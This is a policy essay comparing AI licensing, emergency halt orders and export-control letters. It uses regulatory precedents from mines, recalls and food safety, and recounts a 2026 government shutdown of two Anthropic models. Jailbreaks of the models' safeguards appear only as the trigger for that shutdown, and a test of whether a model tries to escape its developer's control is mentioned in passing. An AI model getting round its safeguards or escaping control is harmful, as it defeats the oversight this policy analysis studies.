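Reporting and audit duties could provide most of the information in the regulator's file. Anderljung and colleagues list mandatory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to inform regulators without licensing. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to CSIS. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency makes meaningful oversight possible. A license does give developers a stronger incentive to provide complete information, because an applicant that submits an incomplete file delays its own release. Under a reporting duty, the regulator has to notice the gap and pursue the company.

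A register of frontier developers would be enough to name a responsible holder. But neither a register nor a license issued to the developer would identify everyone running copies of an open-weight model.

Congress could impose standing conditions through general rules. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposes holding every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards. A license is better for conditions specific to one model, like the shutdown limits written for a particular reactor. An agency could get a similar result by reviewing each developer's framework individually. But if the developer had to wait for its approval before releasing anything, that review would be a prior authorization too.

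Graded sanctions don't require a license either. Anderljung and colleagues describe public announcements, fines and, for serious violations, exclusion from the market. They note that the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies, a job that needs no prior authorization. But a rich company that needs no license might decide a fine is worth paying. A license adds a credible threat to the company's whole business, as airlines' operating certificates did in the 737 MAX grounding.

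A statute can also specify how a halt ends. Congress could require officials to state what the developer must fix, set a deadline for reviewing the repair, and allow an appeal. Deciding what counts as fixed is harder. An agency would have to write standards for AI comparable to the FAA's certification rules, but it could write them without making developers apply for permission.

Before release, however, the law can put the burden of proof on the developer only by requiring prior authorization. A reporting law can make a developer run tests and hand over the results, but the developer can still release the model if the results are inconclusive. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a forum post, observes that the California and New York laws don't empower anyone to block a release, and contrasts them with a system in which deployment "requires a positive finding". The Center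 for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposes such a "standing government permission structure".

Congress could shift the burden of proof to the developer without a license by letting an official halt a released model on modest evidence and keep it offline until the developer shows that it is safe. But the official would have to learn of the danger first, and by then customers might depend on the model or have downloaded its weights. The argument for a license is therefore strongest for dangers that are hard to detect or reverse after release. For dangers that officials can spot early and contain, a well-designed halt order could provide most of the same protection.

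## The case that an emergency order is enough without a license

A federal mine inspector who finds miners in imminent danger can order them out immediately, even though the inspector's agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, doesn't license mines to operate. Supporters of emergency orders for AI want Congress to create a comparable power over models, as the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would.

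American officials can already order halts involving mines, consumer products, vehicles and food that did not need a license. Some of these orders take effect at once, while others have taken years.

| Power | Who decides | What must happen first | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine withdrawal order | An inspector | Nothing beyond the inspector's finding | Immediate |
| Consumer product stop or recall order | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | An opportunity for a formal hearing | Nine years in the magnet case |
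| Action against an imminently hazardous product | A federal judge, or the Commission once it has sued | A lawsuit | Depends on how soon the Commission sues |
| Vehicle recall order | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A chance for the manufacturer to respond | From 27 days to several years after an initial decision |
| Food recall order | The head of the FDA | A chance to recall voluntarily, then an informal hearing | Days |
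| Suspension of a food facility's registration | The head of the FDA | Nothing beyond the FDA's finding; an informal hearing follows within two business days | Immediate |

### Orders on the spot

Under section 817 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, the inspector decides how far the danger extends and orders the mine's operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except a few people such as repair crews. The order must describe the danger in writing, and it lasts until an inspector determines that the danger is over. The operator can ask an independent review commission to cancel the order, but neither the commission nor a court may lift it temporarily while the case is pending.

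The same section has a slower procedure for conditions that could become an imminent danger and that existing technology can't fix. The Labor Secretary must investigate and offer a public hearing before closing the area. A similar procedure might suit a weakness in an AI model's safeguards that nobody yet knows how to repair.

Inspectors sometimes misjudge whether a danger is imminent. In May 1990 an inspector visited a Utah Power & Light mine two days after a complaint that drivers of scoops, a type of mine vehicle, couldn't see well enough. He examined one scoop and issued a withdrawal order. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) vacated the order 17 months later because the danger was not imminent. Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-238-R* summarizes a similar case from Colorado, in which the commission found no imminent danger because methane in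 a coal mine had not reached an explosive level.

Given these rulings, an official who fears that an AI model could help someone build a weapon next year would struggle to show that the danger is impending. If Congress limited emergency orders to imminent dangers, it would protect developers from some mistaken halts but exclude many of the risks that worry supporters of the orders.

### Hearings before orders

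The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) usually has to move more slowly. Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards*, it can order a company to stop distributing a product, or to repair, replace or refund it, but only after offering a formal hearing. During that proceeding, the CPSC can ask a court to stop distribution for up to 30 days at a time.

Section 2061 of title 15 of the U.S. Code gives the CPSC a faster route for products that pose an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury. The agency can sue in federal court for a seizure, a recall or other relief. Once it has sued, it can also issue its own order without a hearing, but it has to rescind the order if the court finds no imminent hazard.

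The CPSC used the slower route against sellers of small, powerful magnets. If a child swallows more than one, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and damage it. In August 2012 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to file a complaint against Zen Magnets, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *CPSC Authorizes the Filing of Another Administrative Complaint Seeking Mandatory Recall* (2012). Other sellers settled, but Zen fought the case:

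- In 2016 an administrative law judge ordered a partial recall. He found that the magnets were not defective when sold with appropriate warnings.
- In October 2017 the commissioners overruled him and ordered refunds and other steps.
- In June 2018 a federal district judge reversed their order, as Mintz (2018), another law firm, reported. The judge found that one commissioner's earlier statements showed bias.
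- In August 2020 an appeals court rejected the finding of bias, according to Simpson (2020), in *10th Circ. Backs CPSC's Zen Magnet Recall Decision*.

The recall went ahead in August 2021, nine years after the complaint. Zen Magnets wrote that it had not sold its 5-millimeter magnets since 2020. A general rule had not worked faster either. The CPSC had adopted a safety standard that effectively banned such magnets, but in 2016 the same appeals court found fault with the agency's factual findings, and the standard lost its force.

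A determined company can resist for nine years when the hearing comes first, but we can't infer from that how long an imminent-hazard lawsuit would have taken.

### Vehicle recalls and the ARC dispute

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects after the vehicles go on sale. Under section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, NHTSA makes an initial decision that a defect exists, gives the manufacturer its evidence, and must give the manufacturer a chance to respond before making a final decision. If it finds a safety defect, it must order a recall. The order doesn't need a court's approval, but the government has to go to court to enforce it if the manufacturer refuses to comply.

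NHTSA rarely orders a recall. Manufacturers started 997 recalls in 2025, and 88 percent of them involved no action by NHTSA, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles once they decide a safety defect exists, so an order matters mainly when a manufacturer disagrees.

ARC Automotive, a Tennessee company, refused NHTSA's request to recall its airbag inflators, which release gas to fill the airbag in a crash. NHTSA believes that welding debris can block the gas outlet in ARC's design, so that pressure builds up and the metal casing bursts. The agency opened its investigation in July 2015 and asked for the recall in April 2023. ARC maintained that there was no defect and that NHTSA's demand rested on a hypothesis (Fortune, 2023).

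NHTSA made its initial decision that September and twice extended the deadline for comments (NHTSA, 2023). It confirmed the decision in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that 49 million vehicles contained about 51 million of the inflators, which had injured at least seven people and killed one in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA backed away from seeking the recall in December and said it would investigate further, after the industry questioned whether all the inflators were defective. The case was still pending when Sidley wrote about it in 2026.

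The decision was hard because very few of the inflators had burst, and NHTSA had to show that a rare failure revealed a defect across tens of millions of them. An AI regulator would face a similar argument if a handful of users had misused a model that millions of others used safely.

NHTSA moved much faster against inflators marked with the initials of DTN, a Chinese manufacturer. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* banned their sale and import on April 29, 2026, with immediate effect. The agency allowed 15 days for comments and issued the final decision 27 days after the initial one. It knew of 12 ruptures, which had killed ten people and severely injured two. DTN suggested that the inflators were counterfeit but offered no evidence, and NHTSA concluded that it could find a defect regardless of who had made them.

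NHTSA followed the same legal procedure in both cases. The DTN case was faster because the evidence was stronger and the opposition weaker. But the first of the 12 ruptures happened in May 2023, almost three years before the ban.

### When the product is already in use

A recall order also has to reach products that people own. Takata's airbag inflators could explode, and in 2015 NHTSA took charge of coordinating the recalls. By that October, 22.5 percent of the 23.4 million airbags then under recall had been fixed, according to *Takata Recall Update* on Cars.com. NHTSA told carmakers to repair nearly 20 million inflators by the end of 2017, but *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (IndustryWeek, 2018) reported that more than 7 million remained unrepaired after the deadline.

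By late 2018 the recalls covered 50 million inflators, and carmakers had not replaced 16.7 million of them, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. Carmakers improved their record by using data analysis to find owners and persuade them to come in. NHTSA later counted about 50 million inflators repaired or otherwise accounted for. But more than 6.4 million vehicles still needed their Takata airbags replaced in 2024, according to Carfax figures in The Truth About Cars' *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired*.

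The DTN ban had the same limit. NHTSA didn't know who had imported the inflators, how many there were or which cars contained them. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component* that one of them killed a driver in Dallas in August 2026, the first such death since the ban.

A developer can shut off a model on its own servers without contacting each customer, so slow airbag repairs are weak evidence against halt orders for hosted models. They are stronger evidence of how hard it would be to recover weights people have already downloaded.

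### Registration without approval

The FDA has a power that falls between a standalone order and the suspension of a license. Most companies that make, process, pack or store food for Americans have to register their facilities with the agency, which doesn't judge whether a facility is safe before registering it. Since 2011, the FDA has been able to suspend a registration when the facility's food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The facility then can't distribute food in the United States.

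The FDA first used this power in November 2012 against Sunland, a peanut butter company in New Mexico, after linking its products to a salmonella outbreak in 20 states. Inspectors had found in the company's records that its own tests detected salmonella in 11 lots of nut butter over about three years. The FDA knew the plant's location from its registration, but the registration didn't include those test results.

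The FDA can also order a food recall if a company refuses to carry one out. It issued its first such order in April 2018, against a Las Vegas company selling a plant product, kratom, that was contaminated with salmonella.

Congress could require frontier developers to register in the same way. A regulator could then suspend a developer's registration even if it had never approved the developer's models. The registration would probably still count as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines the term broadly.

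### Acting before a hearing

Constitutional due process usually requires a hearing before the government takes someone's property. The Supreme Court recognized an exception for emergencies in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors had demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the company refused to hand them over. The Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue for damages afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been unfit to eat.

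The company had pointed out that the poultry was in cold storage, so the city could safely have held a hearing first. The Court left it to the legislature to decide whether a hearing had to come first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it also upheld immediate orders to stop surface mining in dangerous conditions, partly because the law provided for prompt review.

An order to switch off an AI model is easier to justify than an order to destroy food in one respect, because the developer can switch the model back on. But a later lawsuit might offer less protection than it did in 1908. The federal government is generally immune from damages claims over its officials' discretionary decisions, so a developer that won its challenge to the order might still recover nothing for lost business. Fast review would therefore matter more, and Congress could provide compensation for mistaken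 orders.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes deadlines that would help. For an acute threat, a new agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose temporary restrictions. It would then need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, or the restrictions would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

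### What developers would need to prepare

An emergency order for AI would work quickly only if developers had prepared for it. Existing safety laws suggest what preparations to require.

For AI incident reports, the CPSC's reporting rule is a better model than NHTSA's. A company must tell the CPSC immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. A carmaker's duty to notify NHTSA begins when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. An AI developer under a rule like NHTSA's could put off reporting by continuing to investigate.

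Section 30164 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires foreign manufacturers that offer vehicles or parts for import to name an agent who can receive legal notices. The government can also require importers to provide information that helps it track their products. A similar contact for AI would have to be reachable at any hour and have authority to take a model offline.

The June order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company disabled its models for everyone. Regulators could require drills in which a developer turns off one function, then one group of customers, then the whole model, and records how long each step takes. The drills should include internal use and any cloud companies that serve the model. Without these drills, an order could shut down more than a small problem requires or miss copies that are still running.

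### Acting late or on poor evidence

Supporters of licensing reply that an agency with no prior file on a model will act late or on poor evidence. The June order illustrates the risk of poor evidence. According to Rasser, Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary. The Commerce Department restricted the models after a 24-hour scramble. Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

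Rasser's own proposal partly supports this reply. He thinks 72 hours would be enough only because the agency would already have results from a 30-day pre-release review to test the new claim against. Without those results, it would first have to find out how the model normally behaves.

The mine inspector's power has a similar foundation. Federal law requires at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and the government approves certain safety plans for coal mines. The inspector already knows a good deal about the mine and has a right to enter it. The CPSC has much less information to act on. Congress originally let it require notice of new products before they went on sale, but repealed that power in 1981.

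But testing can also produce a file without a license application. Rasser writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has conducted more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with leading developers to test models before release. Congress could make such testing mandatory, as OpenAI has proposed. The center would need more resources, because it has only roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser.

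Better information would still leave some disputes unresolved. NHTSA had investigated ARC's air bag inflators for more than nine years when it backed away from seeking a recall in 2024. The agency had collected a lot of information, but it had to prove a defect, and the inflators stayed in use while it tried.

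## The case that export-control law already supplies the missing permission

The government may not need a new law to halt a frontier model, because export-control law already lets the Commerce Department require a license for a product that has never needed one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), relied on this power at a House hearing in July 2026. He told lawmakers that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they bypass the administration's voluntary review (S&P Global, 2026). He had one example from the month before, when a letter from the Commerce Secretary took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

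### From the June 2 order to the July 1 return

The White House order of June 2 disclaimed mandatory licensing and gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework instead. The agencies also had to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials would then help the developer of a covered model choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it first.

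*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5 soon after the order, while agencies were still working on the framework. Fable, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, was meant for general use. Officials came to believe that users could get around those safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Former White House AI czar David Sacks says the administration asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (summarized in Rozenshtein).

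Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed online.

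On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 remained offline. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, which was 19 days after the letter.

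The two sides still disagree about how well founded the decision was. Kessler told the House that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company added that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If so, officials had a chance to examine the model before its public release, yet an emergency shutdown still followed days later.

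### How a letter created a license requirement

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Many exports under these rules need no license. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 faced no export restrictions before June 12, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

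The department changed this with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular item or transaction. The process works in five steps:

1. BIS decides that a certain kind of transaction carries a risk that the regulations recognize.
2. It sends the company a confidential letter that names the item and the transactions. It doesn't have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments. Kessler said it doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, though they review license applications.
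3. Once the company has the letter, it breaks the law if it carries out those transactions without a license. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).
4. The company stops, applies for a license, or does both.
5. BIS grants the license, refuses it, or changes the requirement.

Anthropic held no license that the department could suspend. Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement on a Friday evening, and the company had to stop because it didn't have a license. Although the letter used licensing terms, it was therefore closer to a standalone order than to the suspension of a pilot's certificate.

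The models came back in a similar way. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote on June 26 that a license would "no longer be required" for the organizations on his list, rather than announcing that he had granted any licenses. The export system has a procedure for deciding license applications, but press accounts of the models' return describe negotiations between the company and the government.

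Commerce had already regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers that might be involved in weapons programs, and they often preceded public rules. Just Security considers the Anthropic letter unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

### The two legal bases

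The letter cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a finding of such a risk some factual basis. But the rule applies to particular countries, and the letter covered everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including Canadians. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

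Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This provision fits the letter's worldwide scope better, but section 4817 requires an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies such a technology. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had gone through that process, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

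Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether a letter that relies on section 4817 needs the extra process.

Another difficulty is that the regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and according to Mayer Brown, the letter never identified that other item. The firm adds that if the department meant to control the models themselves, rather than their weights or source code, it was doing so for the first time.

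The Trump administration had given up a clearer basis a year earlier. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some models' weights on the control list, but in May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

### Whether using a model exports it

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might want to control. They differ in how well they fit export law and how many people a control would affect.

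| Target of the control | Who would lose access | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with, say, a cyberattack | Arguable, because an answer could be information needed for a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Doubtful, because BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

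The letter required a license for the models, and the department applied that requirement to any use of them. The department's authority therefore depends on whether a person who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an American engineer in Ohio shows a French colleague the controlled design of a jet engine, that can count as an export to France.

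A Fable user never sees anything like the engine design, because the weights, architecture and source code stay with the company and the user receives only the answer. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet, the bureau had also concluded that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote on June 30.

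The department's best reply is that access to a model can transfer its abilities abroad even if the weights never move. This can happen through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this to its models.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the human-readable source code. If that risk of laborious copying doesn't create an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should. This argument is persuasive as a reading of the rule's text but less so as policy, because a rival that distills a model gets abilities it can use without ever seeing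 the original weights.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, also counts against the department. The bill would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority to do what it did in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

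Other statutes don't offer an easy substitute. The US government has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, to limit some cloud services for Russia. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. The sanctions rules also have no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later analyses, written with access to the letter's citations, are more skeptical. Together, they suggest that Commerce could defend a control on transferring weights, might be able to defend one on specific dangerous answers, and would struggle to defend one on all use by foreigners.

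### A lawsuit without a clear ending

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform. It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that the model and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the directive and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

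Seven days later the government lifted the controls. That may have made *Legion LegalTech v. United States* moot, because federal courts normally dismiss a case once there is no order left to vacate, although they make an exception for disputes likely to recur and too brief to litigate. Without a ruling, Commerce can send the same kind of letter again, and the next developer won't know whether it has to obey.

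Even a developer that sued at once would have limited grounds, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the main procedural and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer would have to make a narrower argument, such as that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

### How well the shutdown worked as a halt

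The letter worked faster than almost any order American safety regulators issue against products. Even the unusually quick ban on DTN's airbag inflators took weeks. Anthropic could cut customers off the same evening because they reached the models through its service.

The letter's reach was partly an accident. Export controls restrict foreigners, and American customers lost the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A developer that had checked every user's passport could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. The letter also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training their successors. Export controls make sense for keeping a technology from foreign adversaries, but using them to stop a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands depends on the developer not knowing which customers are American.

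The letter also covered people the government had no reason to fear. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce published no standard for its decision. The four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, including:

- whether other public models had the same capability;
- what criteria he would use to lift the requirement;
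- who in the administration would make that decision.

Anthropic argued that the same standard would essentially stop all new frontier releases if it were applied to every company. That may be an overstatement, but nobody outside the government could check the claim without knowing the standard. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, published its reasons for grounding the Boeing 737 MAX.

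Daily talks led the government to ease its restrictions. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick credited "significant progress" and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards, but he didn't elaborate. Axios reported that it wasn't clear how the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

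When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to set up dedicated research teams. It also planned to develop a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating safeguard failures. Bove describes the result as a fragile truce. Although they resemble license conditions, these promises came out of a negotiation in which the government could keep Anthropic's main products offline.

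Supporters of this approach can point out that Anthropic's models came back much sooner than the MAX did. If officials act on early evidence, a quick return limits the harm from a mistake. But the quick return depended on both sides wanting a deal. A developer on worse terms with the administration, or with less to offer, would have had no deadline or hearing to rely on.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new control without a new statute once officials know which technical features worry them. The control would go in 0Y521, a holding category for items that have no permanent classification yet. This would supply the missing standard by holding every developer to the same published threshold, but BIS would still have to show that remote use is an export.

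### Requests backed by the threat of a letter

The June letter affected how other companies released their models. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios reported the government's green light on July 8.

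The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the government chooses trusted partners or what happens when a test goes badly, and several senators have written to ask.

On September 29 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

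The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force would commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control and accountability. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one leader began building a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

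Dates for the commitments were set on December 3. Besides hiring its external auditor, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also doesn't make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

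These arrangements give officials more information and more contact with developers, but no authority for the SI Force to take a model offline. To stop one, it would have to persuade the developer or turn to an agency with legal power, such as Commerce.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that a series of steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. Its best evidence is the GPT-5.6 launch. Kessler's later remark about "tools at our disposal" linked the voluntary process to a penalty for avoiding it. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the approval requirement in the MONITOR Act, one of the bills that would replace this practice, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

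The Center also argues that the June 12 letter starkly contradicts the June 2 order. The two do conflict as policy, since the government promised a voluntary process and imposed a license requirement ten days later. But they can coexist legally, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and the letter relied on older law.

But the practice lacks a licensing law's general ban on operating without permission. Anthropic broke no licensing law when it released Fable 5, and OpenAI would have broken none if it had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Officials would have had to send another letter with the same legal weaknesses.

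A company might still prefer to wait. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. A developer in that position has good reason to accept a two-week delay, even if its lawyers expect to win. The threat can therefore work as long as no developer challenges it. If one does and a court decides that remote use isn't an export, Commerce would lose its means of shutting off a hosted model, and the voluntary process would no longer be backed by a penalty.

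## The case against requiring permission to release AI

Opponents of licensing think a company should be free to release a model unless doing so breaks a law, a principle the policy analyst Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation". They therefore don't want Congress to fix the legal weaknesses in the government's control over AI releases. Some also reject emergency powers. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the AI Kill Switch Act as bad policy inspired by science fiction.

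Some of the objections apply only to licensing. Others, including the one about free speech, apply to any power to halt a model.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

A rule that requires government permission before speaking is a prior restraint, and American courts view such rules with great suspicion. Whether an AI licensing requirement would be one depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

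One argument against requiring permission to release AI goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required a license to publish it, and the State Department refused him one for both the program and his paper about it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use human-readable source code to explain ideas to each other. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the decision is not binding.

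In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The ruling still allowed the government to regulate what code does, and the Second Circuit took the same approach a year later when it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

The most recent appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's February 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, is narrower. It held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. Judges have to ask who is communicating through the code, with whom and for what purpose. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printing guns, lost because its complaint didn't explain what the files expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line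 on Tech Regulation* (2026) points out that the ruling also helps companies whose code is expressive.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) on November 25, and the Court has not yet said whether it will take the case.

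Publishing a model's weights is more like Bernstein's case than selling a service is, because the developer puts a file online for anyone to download. But Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine and that even an expert can't read ideas in them. Mark and Scher agree about weights, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss. If courts follow this reasoning, a requirement to get a license before publishing weights would face few First Amendment obstacles.

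A company that sells access to a model through an API publishes no code, so its free-speech claim rests on the model's answers and its customers' right to receive them. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons 2026) argues that many answers are protected speech. The first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to decide it at an early stage, and the case then settled. Rozenshtein accepts that stopping people from using a model might violate their rights even if its weights aren't speech. He notes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its machine code. The speech objection may therefore be stronger for hosted models, which are also the ones a regulator could most easily control.

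Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive even if the First Amendment applies. Courts have accepted permit systems for speech when the law has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval;
- prompt decisions;
- access to judicial review;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Placing the burden of proof on the government is awkward for supporters of licensing, who value a license mainly because it makes the developer prove its model safe.

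Courts don't require these safeguards if a rule is neutral about the content of speech. A test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's control might qualify, but a test of whether it explains how to make a bioweapon probably would not. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do so, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups.

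An emergency order would face the same objection, possibly in a harsher form, because ordering one named model offline resembles an injunction against a newspaper. Mark and Scher read the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage for such an injunction. A license with published standards might do better in court.

### Favors, threats and content demands

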